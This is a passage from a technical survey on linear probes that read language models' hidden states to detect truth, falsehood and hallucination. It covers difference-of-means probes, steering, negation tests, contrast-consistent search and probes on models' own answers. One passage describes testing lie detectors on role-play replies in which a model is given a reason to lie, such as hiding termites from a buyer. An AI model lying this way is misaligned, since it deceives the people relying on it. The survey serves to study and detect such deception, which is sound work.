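Here μ⁺ is the average hidden state of the true training statements and μ⁻ is the average for the false ones. A statement's score depends on θ · h, which measures how far its hidden state *h* lies along the direction θ. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe, and others call it a difference-of-means probe.

An example with hidden states of only two numbers shows why one might prefer the difference of means to logistic regression. Suppose truth adds 1 to the first number and falsehood subtracts 1, while an unrelated feature, such as the statement's length, adds the same amount *f* to both numbers. A true statement then has the hidden state (1 + f, f) and a false one (−1 + f, f). If *f* has the same average in both classes, the difference of means is (2, 0), which is the direction in which truth moves the hidden state.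 The best classifier instead uses the direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels *f*. Logistic regression tends towards this direction, which separates the classes better, but moving a hidden state along it also changes the second number, which has nothing to do with truth.

The experiments fit this account. The difference-of-means probes transferred to other datasets about as well as the alternatives. Marks and Tegmark could also make the model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by altering its hidden states as it ran. In these interventions, the difference-of-means directions influenced the output more than directions found by other methods. This is evidence for the fourth premise in the previous section, that the model uses the signal.

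Marks and Tegmark also considered whether the probes merely separate probable from improbable text. For the plain statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability that the largest model gave the statement. For the negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Japan", the correlation was −0.63. The most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false, so a probe that tracked only probability would tend to get negated statements backwards. As a further check, Marks and Tegmark included a dataset of nonfactual text with probable and improbable endings, and concluded that probability does not explain the structure they found.

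*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a model trained to predict text would separate true from false statements. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, then working out whether the text so far is reliable helps to predict what comes next. In the paper, a one-layer model trained on such data memorised individual facts within a few steps, and only much later began to separate true from false statements along a line, which improved its predictions. Experiments on ordinary pretrained models supported the explanation, though the one-layer model shows only one way a truth direction could arise.

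### Steering with a truth probe

If a probe finds a direction that affects a model's output, researchers can try to use that direction to make the model more truthful. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) proposed this a few months before *The Geometry of Truth*. The method needs questions with answers marked true or false. It trains probes on the outputs of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another, and selects the heads whose probes best distinguish true answers from false ones. While the model writes an answer, the method shifts the outputs of those heads in the direction associated with true answers.

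The experiments used LLaMA and two models derived from it, Alpaca and Vicuna. The survey of deception research cited above reports that the method raised a finetuned LLaMA model's score from about a third to 65% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. This is a large change for a method that does not change the model's weights. But a shift could raise the score by making the model less likely to endorse popular beliefs in general, so the improvement does not show that the direction represents truth.

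### The negation test

A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, so a probe that detects truth should give them opposite labels. If it labels "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" as false, it should label "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'" as true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, applied this test to Azaria and Mitchell's probe a year before they proposed their criteria for belief. The model was LLaMA 30b, according to their summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

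The probe, trained only on affirmative statements, did not generalize to negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned a feature that coincides with truth in the training data but not beyond it. Close association between words would be such a feature. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China", which is true, and "Beijing is not in China", which is false.

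Marks and Tegmark found that a linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic transferred to other topics and to forms of statement not in its training data, whereas a probe trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. This left it unclear whether the models have one truth direction or a separate one for each kind of statement.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an answer with two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does so only for affirmative statements, and for negated ones it points the opposite way. They approximate the hidden state of a statement by

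h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average hidden state for the topic and kind of statement, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Multiplying out the signs gives four cases.

| Statement | Example | Shift from the average |
|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | Beijing is in China | t_G + t_P |
| False, affirmative | Beijing is in Peru | −t_G − t_P |
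| True, negated | Beijing is not in Peru | t_G − t_P |
| False, negated | Beijing is not in China | −t_G + t_P |

The formula explains the failed test. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the direction t_G + t_P. The averages of true and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. Apart from a constant factor, the gap between them that the probe can detect is

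(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If t_G and t_P have about the same length, the gap is close to zero and the probe does no better than chance. If t_P is longer, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels the t_P terms and leaves t_G.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares, mainly in the chat version of Llama 3 8B, and tested them on topics they had left out of the fit. t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC close to 1, whether the statements were affirmative or negated. For t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones, meaning that false negated statements almost always scored higher than true ones. They found similar pairs of directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA 2 and Mistral families.

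Their classifier combines a statement's position along t_G with its position along a third direction, which indicates whether the statement is negated, because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs. It was right 93.9% of the time on unseen topics. Logistic regression trained on the same mixture reached 94.6% and a difference-of-means probe 92.2%, so most of the improvement on negation comes from the training data rather than the classifier's design.

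The new classifier did better than the other probes in a more demanding test. The researchers gave the model role-playing scenarios with and without a reason to lie, such as an estate agent selling a house with termites, and applied the probes to its replies. One researcher sorted 208 replies by hand, and only the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies counted. The classifier was right on 93.8% of these, compared with 90.5% for the difference of means and 79% for logistic regression. However, the prompt tells the model about the termites, so a reply that denies them contradicts the prompt as well as the facts of the story. The test therefore doesn't show whether the probes detect falsehood or contradiction of the prompt.

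When Bürger and colleagues removed the two directions from the hidden states, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the direction it found did not work on other topics. Statements about cities evidently have features of their own that correlate with truth. The researchers therefore balanced the topics in their training data, and they claim only that the truth-related part of the hidden states has at least two dimensions.

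Bürger and colleagues found that a truth direction learned from affirmative and negated statements also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or". They did not test whether changing the hidden states along their directions would change the model's output. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* also examined how truth directions carry over to logically transformed statements and to question answering. Probes can handle negation in simple statements if their training data include it, but they may still fail when the subject or setting changes.

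### How much one direction explains

Researchers have also built increasingly elaborate probes, some of which track hidden states across layers or learn which layers to attend to. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) tests whether such probes are needed for text the model is given. It uses three models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets that contain both factual and hallucinated text: TruthfulQA and two dialogue collections, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

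| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only the difference-of-means direction | 0.834 |
| All dimensions, ordinary logistic regression | 0.928 |
| All dimensions, regularised logistic regression | 0.952 |
| All dimensions except the difference-of-means direction | 0.499 |

Regularised logistic regression penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. It did as well as an MLP on the same hidden states, and better than the twelve more complex designs that Lee and colleagues built for comparison. Lee and colleagues' version of Azaria and Mitchell's network scored 0.919.

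Lee and colleagues emphasise the fall to 0.499 and interpret it as showing that the difference of means is necessary for detection, but for a linear probe the fall follows from the arithmetic. Removing the difference of means gives the two classes the same average hidden state. When a logistic regression starts with all its weights at zero, the change that would most reduce its training error is proportional to the difference between the two averages. If that difference is zero, no small change reduces the error, and because the error has no other low points, zero weights are the best solution. The probe then gives every example the same score. The same would happen to a probe for tense or any other label if its difference of means were removed.

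In the example with two numbers, the difference-of-means direction mixes truth with *f*, so a probe restricted to it makes mistakes, while a probe that sees both numbers can subtract *f*. Judging from the other rows, something similar seems to happen here. A method that combines the difference of means with a careful estimate of how the dimensions vary together reached 0.920, which closes about 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. The remaining dimensions therefore help mostly by cancelling noise. This result and the MLP's failure to improve on logistic regression are good evidence that a linear probe is enough for such data.

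Some simple alternatives did not explain the result. Text length gave an AUROC of at most 0.61, and randomly assigned labels gave 0.50. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, gave 0.533. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, pushing hidden states towards the hallucinated average made its answers on TruthfulQA less truthful, and removing that direction made them more truthful. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude every confound without testing text that the models write freely.

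The 0.952 applies only to supplied text. In a small pilot, Lee and colleagues computed the difference-of-means direction from supplied answers to TruthfulQA and tested it on 817 examples that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered itself. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing, whereas a probe trained and tested on the supplied answers had reached 0.943. A direction computed from the model's own answers was almost at right angles to the one from the supplied answers. The pilot covered one model and one dataset, but it is enough to show that the 0.952 is not evidence that a probe can detect a model's own errors.

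The directions for the three datasets were also almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. When the researchers split TruthfulQA into halves with different categories of question, the cosine between their directions was 0.85. They attribute the contrast to different types of hallucination. A related explanation is that the labels differ in meaning, since TruthfulQA's labels concern whether an answer is false, while a reply in a dialogue dataset can be unfaithful to its source without being false.

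### Contrast-consistent search

All the probes described so far need truth labels. That is a serious limitation if the aim is to learn something from a model that people don't already know, or to avoid training the probe on people's misconceptions. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which finds a direction without labels. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question.

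1. Write each question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both versions and store a hidden state for each.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the obvious difference between the two, which is the last word.
4. Fit a linear probe that turns the two hidden states into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" version is true.

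The fitting in the last step minimises the average of the following loss over all questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises inconsistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every question would satisfy this term, so the second term requires one of the two probabilities to be close to zero. To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which are both estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes".

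Suppose the probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The answer is "Yes" with a probability of (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. The table compares this with other possible outputs.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Inconsistency | Lack of confidence | Loss | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
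| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The first and last rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the method can divide the questions into two groups without determining which group has the answer "Yes". Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy both ways on the test set and reported the higher figure. This step used labels and meant that no score could fall below 50%. They also described how statements joined by "and" could in principle identify the "Yes" group without labels.

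They tested six models on ten datasets. The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Model's answer" means the answer the model gives the higher probability, after a correction that makes both answers equally frequent. The mean leaves out one of the six models, T0, which had been trained on most of the datasets.

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
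| Model's answer | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

CCS was four points more accurate on average than the models' own answers, though much of that advantage came from T5. It was 12.5 points less accurate than a probe trained with labels. Several of the tasks asked about the sentiment of a review or the topic of a text, so a "true" statement was often a correct description of the text.

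One experiment tested whether putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt would mislead the models. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's hidden states still separated right from wrong answers even though its output had become less reliable.

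### Features that fit the loss equally well

Burns and colleagues had assumed that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this is wrong. Take any yes/no feature *h* of the questions, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters, and let *h* be 1 or 0 accordingly. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h is perfectly consistent and perfectly confident:

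[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

It reaches the lowest possible loss, and its answers depend only on the number of letters. A second theorem shows how to turn any CCS probe into another that has the same loss but gives any chosen set of answers. The last row of the earlier loss table gives an example with a single question, where swapping the two probabilities reverses the answer without changing the loss.

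The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can compute the feature from the hidden states or that training will find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the method finds in practice, using positive and negative film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest.

CCS recovered the sentiment well with the ordinary prompts, but its accuracy fell to 50% with the extra words. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. The same happened with two other unsupervised methods, one based on PCA and one that sorts the hidden states into two clusters.

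This feature can satisfy the consistency condition even though both versions of a question end in the same word. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model's hidden states may encode combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana". Such a combination differs between the two versions, and subtracting one average for the whole dataset doesn't remove it.

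A more realistic experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. Each prompt included a randomly chosen statement that a character called Alice considered the review positive or negative. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's sentiment poorly. This does not prove that they had found a representation of Alice's beliefs because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, they may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the label at the end.

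In another experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion about the final example. In earlier examples, she classified all texts correctly except those about companies, which she always misclassified because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes misclassified the texts about companies, as Alice would, while the other two methods mostly gave the right topic. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect with three other models, on which ordinary CCS remained accurate, so this result is weaker evidence than the one with random words.

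Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and the PCA method agreed on more answers than expected from their separate accuracies. The PCA method takes the direction along which the differences between the two versions vary most, and does not impose consistency. Writing the questions in pairs may therefore contribute more to CCS's accuracy than its loss does.

Laurito and colleagues tried to repair the method by changing the normalisation. They average the two hidden states of each question, cluster these averages, and then subtract separate means for the "Yes" and "No" states within each cluster. Questions ending in "Banana" should form one cluster and those ending in "Shed" another, so the subtraction removes the effect of the word. It should not remove truth, because each pair contains one true and one false version, and their difference cancels in the average. The table shows the accuracy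 on sentiment for Mistral-7B.

| Distraction and method | Ordinary normalisation | By cluster | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words, PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion, CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion, PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The repair recovers much of the lost accuracy, except for the PCA method with Alice's opinion. It works only on distractions that divide the questions into recognisable clusters, and any yes/no feature that remains can still satisfy the loss function.

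The new normalisation also does not correct for the wording of the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues found that unsupervised probes became more accurate on TruthfulQA when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor or asked for questions to be taken literally. Laurito and colleagues saw the same pattern in Mistral-7B with CommonClaim, a set of general claims that includes common misconceptions. The PCA method's accuracy was 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.79 with either of the other two, with or without the normalisation. A probe trained with labels scored 0.81 with all three prompts. The hidden states therefore contained the information each time, but the unsupervised method did not pick it out with the plain prompt.

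## Errors and unsupported claims in the model's own output

A detector that warns users about false answers has to work on text that the model writes itself. In the pilot by Lee and colleagues, a direction computed from supplied answers did no better than guessing on the model's own answers, which suggests that judging the model's own text is a different task from judging supplied text. The tasks differ in which texts the probe encounters, not in how the model processes them. A hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the states for "Hartford" after the same prompt are the same whether the model generated the word or a researcher typed it.

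Researchers who write false statements can pick any wrong word, including words the model would almost never produce. A model's own errors usually consist of words that it gave a high probability. With greedy decoding, each token is the one the model ranked most probable. If a probe trained on such statements learned to detect improbable words, it would therefore miss the model's own errors.

The hidden states at an answer the model has generated mix information about the question, the wording of the answer and whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model names the wrong actor for a film role. Its hidden states may reflect that the film is obscure, that the name is common, or that the name does not fit the role. Any of these could help a probe predict the error, but only the last concerns whether this particular answer is right.

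### From questions to labelled hidden states

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let models answer freely, as they would for a user, and then tested where in the answer a probe could best detect errors. They counted any error as a hallucination, whether a false fact or a wrong calculation. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Give the model a question, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", and save its answer.
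2. Compare the answer with the reference answer, "Hartford", and label it correct or incorrect.
3. Choose a layer and a token position, and store the hidden state found there.
4. Fit a linear probe to the stored hidden states and test it on other questions.

The labels apply to one model's answers, so a researcher who switches to another model has to generate and label a new set. Orgad and colleagues left out refusals and chose the probe's layer using separate validation data. They mostly used simple rules for the comparison in step 2, so any labeling errors from those rules end up in the probe's training data.

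They ran the procedure on ten datasets with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The datasets included trivia questions (TriviaQA), mathematics problems, and a test of whether models rely on gender stereotypes to interpret pronouns (Winobias).

### The exact-answer token

A chat model asked for the capital of Connecticut might answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and continue for several sentences. Many earlier studies probed the last token of the answer, which may have little to do with Hartford. Orgad and colleagues instead probed the exact-answer tokens, which are the tokens that would change whether the answer is correct if they were modified, regardless of the text that follows. They extracted these tokens by prompting an instruction-tuned model with a few examples.

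The table shows AUROC for the two instruction-tuned models. The logit baseline uses the lowest raw score the model gave to any exact-answer token when it wrote them. For the self-evaluation baseline, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true.

| Model and method | TriviaQA | Winobias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, self-evaluation | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Mistral, lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
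| Mistral, probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Mistral, probe at the last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Mistral, probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3, self-evaluation | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3, lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3, probe at the end of the question | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3, probe at the last token | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
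| Llama 3, probe at the exact answer | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised AUROC in all six cases, by between 0.02 and 0.18. The probe's lead over the logits varies much more. It exceeds 0.3 for both models on Winobias but is only 0.04 for Llama 3 on TriviaQA, so on those questions the model's ordinary output contains most of what the probe detects.

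The signal also changes over the course of an answer. It is strong immediately after the question, weakens as the model starts to write, peaks at the exact answer and rises again, less strongly, towards the end. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question, since the model has not yet written an answer.

They then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. They scored each probe by the larger of its AUROC and one minus its AUROC, so a probe that ranked most answers the wrong way round, with an AUROC of 0.3, scored 0.7. This score never falls below 0.5, and it overstates a probe's usefulness to someone who cannot check whether its ranking is reversed on new data.

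Most scores were above 0.5, but they rarely exceeded those of the logit baseline, which needs no training. The clearest exceptions were pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two sets of common-sense problems. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness rather than a universal one. Equal scores remove much of the reason to assume a universal signal, although the probe and the logits may catch different errors.

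### Kinds of error and the choice between answers

A single answer does not show whether the model would give the same answer again, so Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes to predict this pattern from the hidden states of one greedy answer. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models.

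| Pattern in 30 samples | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Refuses at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Correct at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| The same incorrect answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| A correct and an incorrect answer at similar rates | 0.61–0.68 |
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

The probes were much better at recognising questions on which the model gives many different answers than questions on which it repeats one mistake. This is a serious weakness because repeated mistakes, which may come from familiar but misleading associations, are also hard to catch by sampling more answers and checking whether they disagree.

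In another experiment, the probe trained to detect errors scored all 30 answers to a question, and the researchers kept the answer with the highest score. This gave higher accuracy on TriviaQA, Winobias and the mathematics problems than using greedy decoding, picking one of the 30 answers at random or picking the most frequent answer. The gain was minimal where Mistral was already mostly correct, but it reached 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model usually answered incorrectly or showed no clear preference.

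Some of that gain comes from how the groups were formed. If the most frequent answer is wrong by definition, choosing it must fail, and almost any other rule will look better. The improvement across whole datasets doesn't have this problem. The experiment also shows that the probe does more than recognise difficult questions, because that alone would not help it choose between 30 answers to the same question.

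Orgad and colleagues interpret the result as a disconnect between what the model encodes and what it writes. But the probe was trained on many labelled answers, and the model had no such help when it generated its own. The experiment shows that the hidden states contain information that could improve the choice of answer, but not that the model had already identified the correct one.

### Reading the hidden states before the answer

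A probe on the last token of the prompt could warn a user, or start a search for evidence, before the model writes anything. Trying to predict errors this early is reasonable with greedy decoding, because the prompt already determines the answer. With random sampling, the same prompt can lead to a correct answer one time and an incorrect one the next, but a probe that reads only the prompt must give both the same score.

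Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, tested such a detector on six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In each layer, it fits a logistic regression to the output of every attention head at the last prompt token and keeps the head that best separates the training examples. It then averages the scores over all *m* layers:

score = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ) / m

Here each *L* is one layer's estimate of the log-odds that the text is false. The standard method for learning a separate weight for each of m layers has to estimate m(m + 1)/2 variances and covariances, which is 528 for a model with 32 layers. On datasets of supplied statements, learned weights and the plain average differed by at most 0.007 in AUROC. The average also beat the best single layer by 0.006 to 0.052. With a sixteenth of the training data, learned weights without a correction for the small sample did up to 0.092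 worse than the average. Different layers evidently carry much the same information, and averaging them mainly reduces noise.

Of the four benchmarks, only TruthfulQA required the detector to predict errors the model had not yet made, and AUROC there ranged from 0.712 to 0.810. AUROC was higher on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, from 0.953 to 0.985, but the prompt in that test already contained the claim, so a detector working "before generation" was judging text the model had already read.

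Guo and colleagues also compared their detector with HalluGuard, a method that scores the finished answer. On TruthfulQA, HalluGuard reached only 0.516 to 0.606. This is weak evidence that reading early is better, because the two detectors differ in much more than timing. HalluGuard also stayed below 0.59 on the supplied statements, where both methods had access to the whole claim.

A fair comparison changes only the token position. In the earlier table, probes at the exact answer scored 0.06 to 0.23 higher than probes at the end of the question. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) makes a similar comparison with questions about a supplied passage. With English questions, moving the probe from the last prompt token to the last answer token raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.811 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.755 to 0.894 for Mistral 7B and from 0.771 to 0.837 for Qwen2.5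 7B. A good part of the signal is therefore available before the answer, but the answer adds to it.

The position within the answer still matters. For Mistral on TriviaQA, a probe at the end of the question scored 0.76, while one at the last answer token scored 0.71, even though it could draw on the entire answer. Probing before the answer is generated may therefore work better than probing afterward at an uninformative token.

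### Questions that mix Hindi and English

Singh mainly wanted to find out whether these probes still work on Hinglish, in which speakers mix Hindi and English within a sentence. He took Hindi questions and passages, kept their grammar and function words, and aimed to replace 40% of the other words with English ones from a bilingual dictionary. He then trained probes on answers to purely Hindi or purely English questions and tested them on answers to the Hinglish ones.

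The AUROC ranged from 0.876 to 0.991. Probes trained on Hindi did better than probes trained on English for all three models and at both token positions, which is unsurprising because the artificial Hinglish has Hindi grammar. The largest drop was for Qwen2.5 at the last prompt token, where a probe trained on English scored 0.876 and one trained on Hinglish scored 0.962.

These figures are less impressive than they look. An answer counted as faithful if it shared enough words with the reference answer. By this measure, 60.9% of Mistral's answers were faithful in English, but less than 1% were in Hindi (17 of 2,242) and in Hinglish. An AUROC based on so few faithful examples is unreliable. The labels may also be wrong, since a correct answer in English would share no words with a Hindi reference. If the models sometimes switched language, a probe could have succeeded by detecting the switch.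 The test provides some evidence that a probe can transfer between languages, but not that it detects hallucination in either one.

*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) covered more languages by translating two English datasets into French, Bangla and Amharic. It reported an AUROC of up to 0.986 in English with a large classifier that tracks hidden states across layers. However, the models it probed, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, had not written the answers. For TriviaQA, the correct answers came from the dataset and the incorrect ones from another model, Gemma 2 2B, so a classifier could do well by recognising the source of an answer. The result therefore does not show that a model's hidden states reveal its own errors.

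### Errors inside long answers

A model writing several paragraphs about a court case may get the verdict right but invent the judge's name, so one label for the whole answer is of little use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as the model writes it. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations because these have clear boundaries in the text, unlike claims, which may span a whole sentence.

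The dataset consists of long answers to thousands of prompts about topics such as biology, law and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, marked the entities in these answers and labelled each as supported or not, counting those with insufficient evidence as hallucinated. Its labels agreed with a human's in 84% of 50 cases. The linear probe scores each token by logistic regression, and an entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and the probe should not be trained to flag "born" as well. Training therefore shifts gradually from scoring all tokens separately to using the highest score in each entity.

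Obeso and colleagues also trained a variant with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small additions to the model's layers. The adapters change the hidden states to make hallucinations easier to detect, so only the linear probe shows what the original model already encodes. The table compares the AUROC of both versions with that of the best of three uncertainty measures, including semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The training data included neither HealthBench, a set of medical questions, nor MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

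| Model and test set | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | With adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, LongFact (long answers) | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HealthBench (long answers) | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LongFact (long answers) | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, HealthBench (long answers) | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
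| Llama 3.3 70B, TriviaQA | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The linear probe had a clear advantage on long answers, but the smaller model's own uncertainty was slightly more informative on the short trivia answers and the mathematics problems. Probes trained only on the short answers in TriviaQA remained about 0.10 behind on long answers however many examples they had, while probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on TriviaQA.

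A probe with an AUROC of 0.87 still makes many mistakes. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the linear probe on the 70-billion-parameter model caught 65% of the hallucinated ones in LongFact. If 200 out of 1,000 entities were hallucinated, it would catch 130, miss 70 and wrongly flag 80 supported ones.

Obeso and colleagues also used the version with adapters to stop the model whenever a token's score crossed a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the 70-billion-parameter model normally attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it more often made the remaining answers more accurate, but a meaningful reduction in hallucinations meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical. Their method may also miss a false connection between two real entities, because neither entity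 is wrong by itself.

A more flexible probe might do better. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained linear and MLP probes on Qwen2.5 7B with similar data. They reported that the MLP had a higher AUROC than the linear probe on LongFact (0.953 vs. 0.902) and TriviaQA (0.922 vs. 0.834), but a lower one on HealthBench (0.955 vs. 0.965).

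These results are hard to trust. The reported AUROC equals the reported accuracy to four decimal places for both probes on all four test sets, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If the figures are accuracies, they are little evidence that the probes detect hallucinations, because most tokens in a long answer are not hallucinated and a probe can be highly accurate while flagging almost none. On an extended version of LongFact, the MLP detected 8% of the hallucinated tokens at its chosen cut-off and the linear probe detected 58%. Also, Llama 3.1 8B, not Qwen, wrote the answers for TriviaQA and HealthBench. Singh found that an MLP improved AUROC by at most 0.013 on English answers when he probed the last answer token, so there is little reason yet to prefer an MLP.

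### Whether a passage supports the answer

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches for relevant passages and puts them into the prompt. A response is faithful if the passages support everything in it. A faithful response can still be factually wrong, as in the example of the brochure that names Sydney as Australia's capital.

RAGTruth is a collection of about 18,000 responses from six language models, in which people marked the unsupported words. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) used it to train a logistic regression that predicts whether any part of a response lacks support. The prediction is based on the hidden states of a separate model, the observer, as it reads the passages, the question and the finished response. The method doesn't use the internal states of the model that wrote the response.

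The researchers averaged the hidden states of all the response tokens at a layer near the middle of the network. This worked much better than using one token, presumably because an unsupported detail can appear anywhere in the response. Using the last token before the response was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.522 to 0.524.

They also had to restrict the probe. With 15,090 training responses and thousands of numbers per hidden state, an unrestricted version reached an AUROC of up to 0.9995 on its training data but only 0.786 to 0.851 on new responses. Reducing each hidden state to its 512 main components closed most of this gap, and a stronger penalty on large weights worked about as well. The table shows AUROC on 2,700 test responses.

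| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asking the observer directly, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.661 |
| MiniCheck, a model trained to verify claims against a text | 0.663 |
| LettuceDetect-large, a text classifier trained on RAGTruth | 0.864 |
| Probe on the observer, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 |
| Probe on the observer, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 |
| Average of LettuceDetect-large and the 14B probe | 0.924 |

Probes on the other two observers, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored between the 3B and 14B probes. Each probe scored at least 0.166 higher than the same observer did when asked directly. This comparison favours the probes because they were trained on thousands of labelled responses, while the observers were given a single untested prompt without examples. Llama 3.1 8B scored below chance with that prompt, which suggests a problem with the wording.

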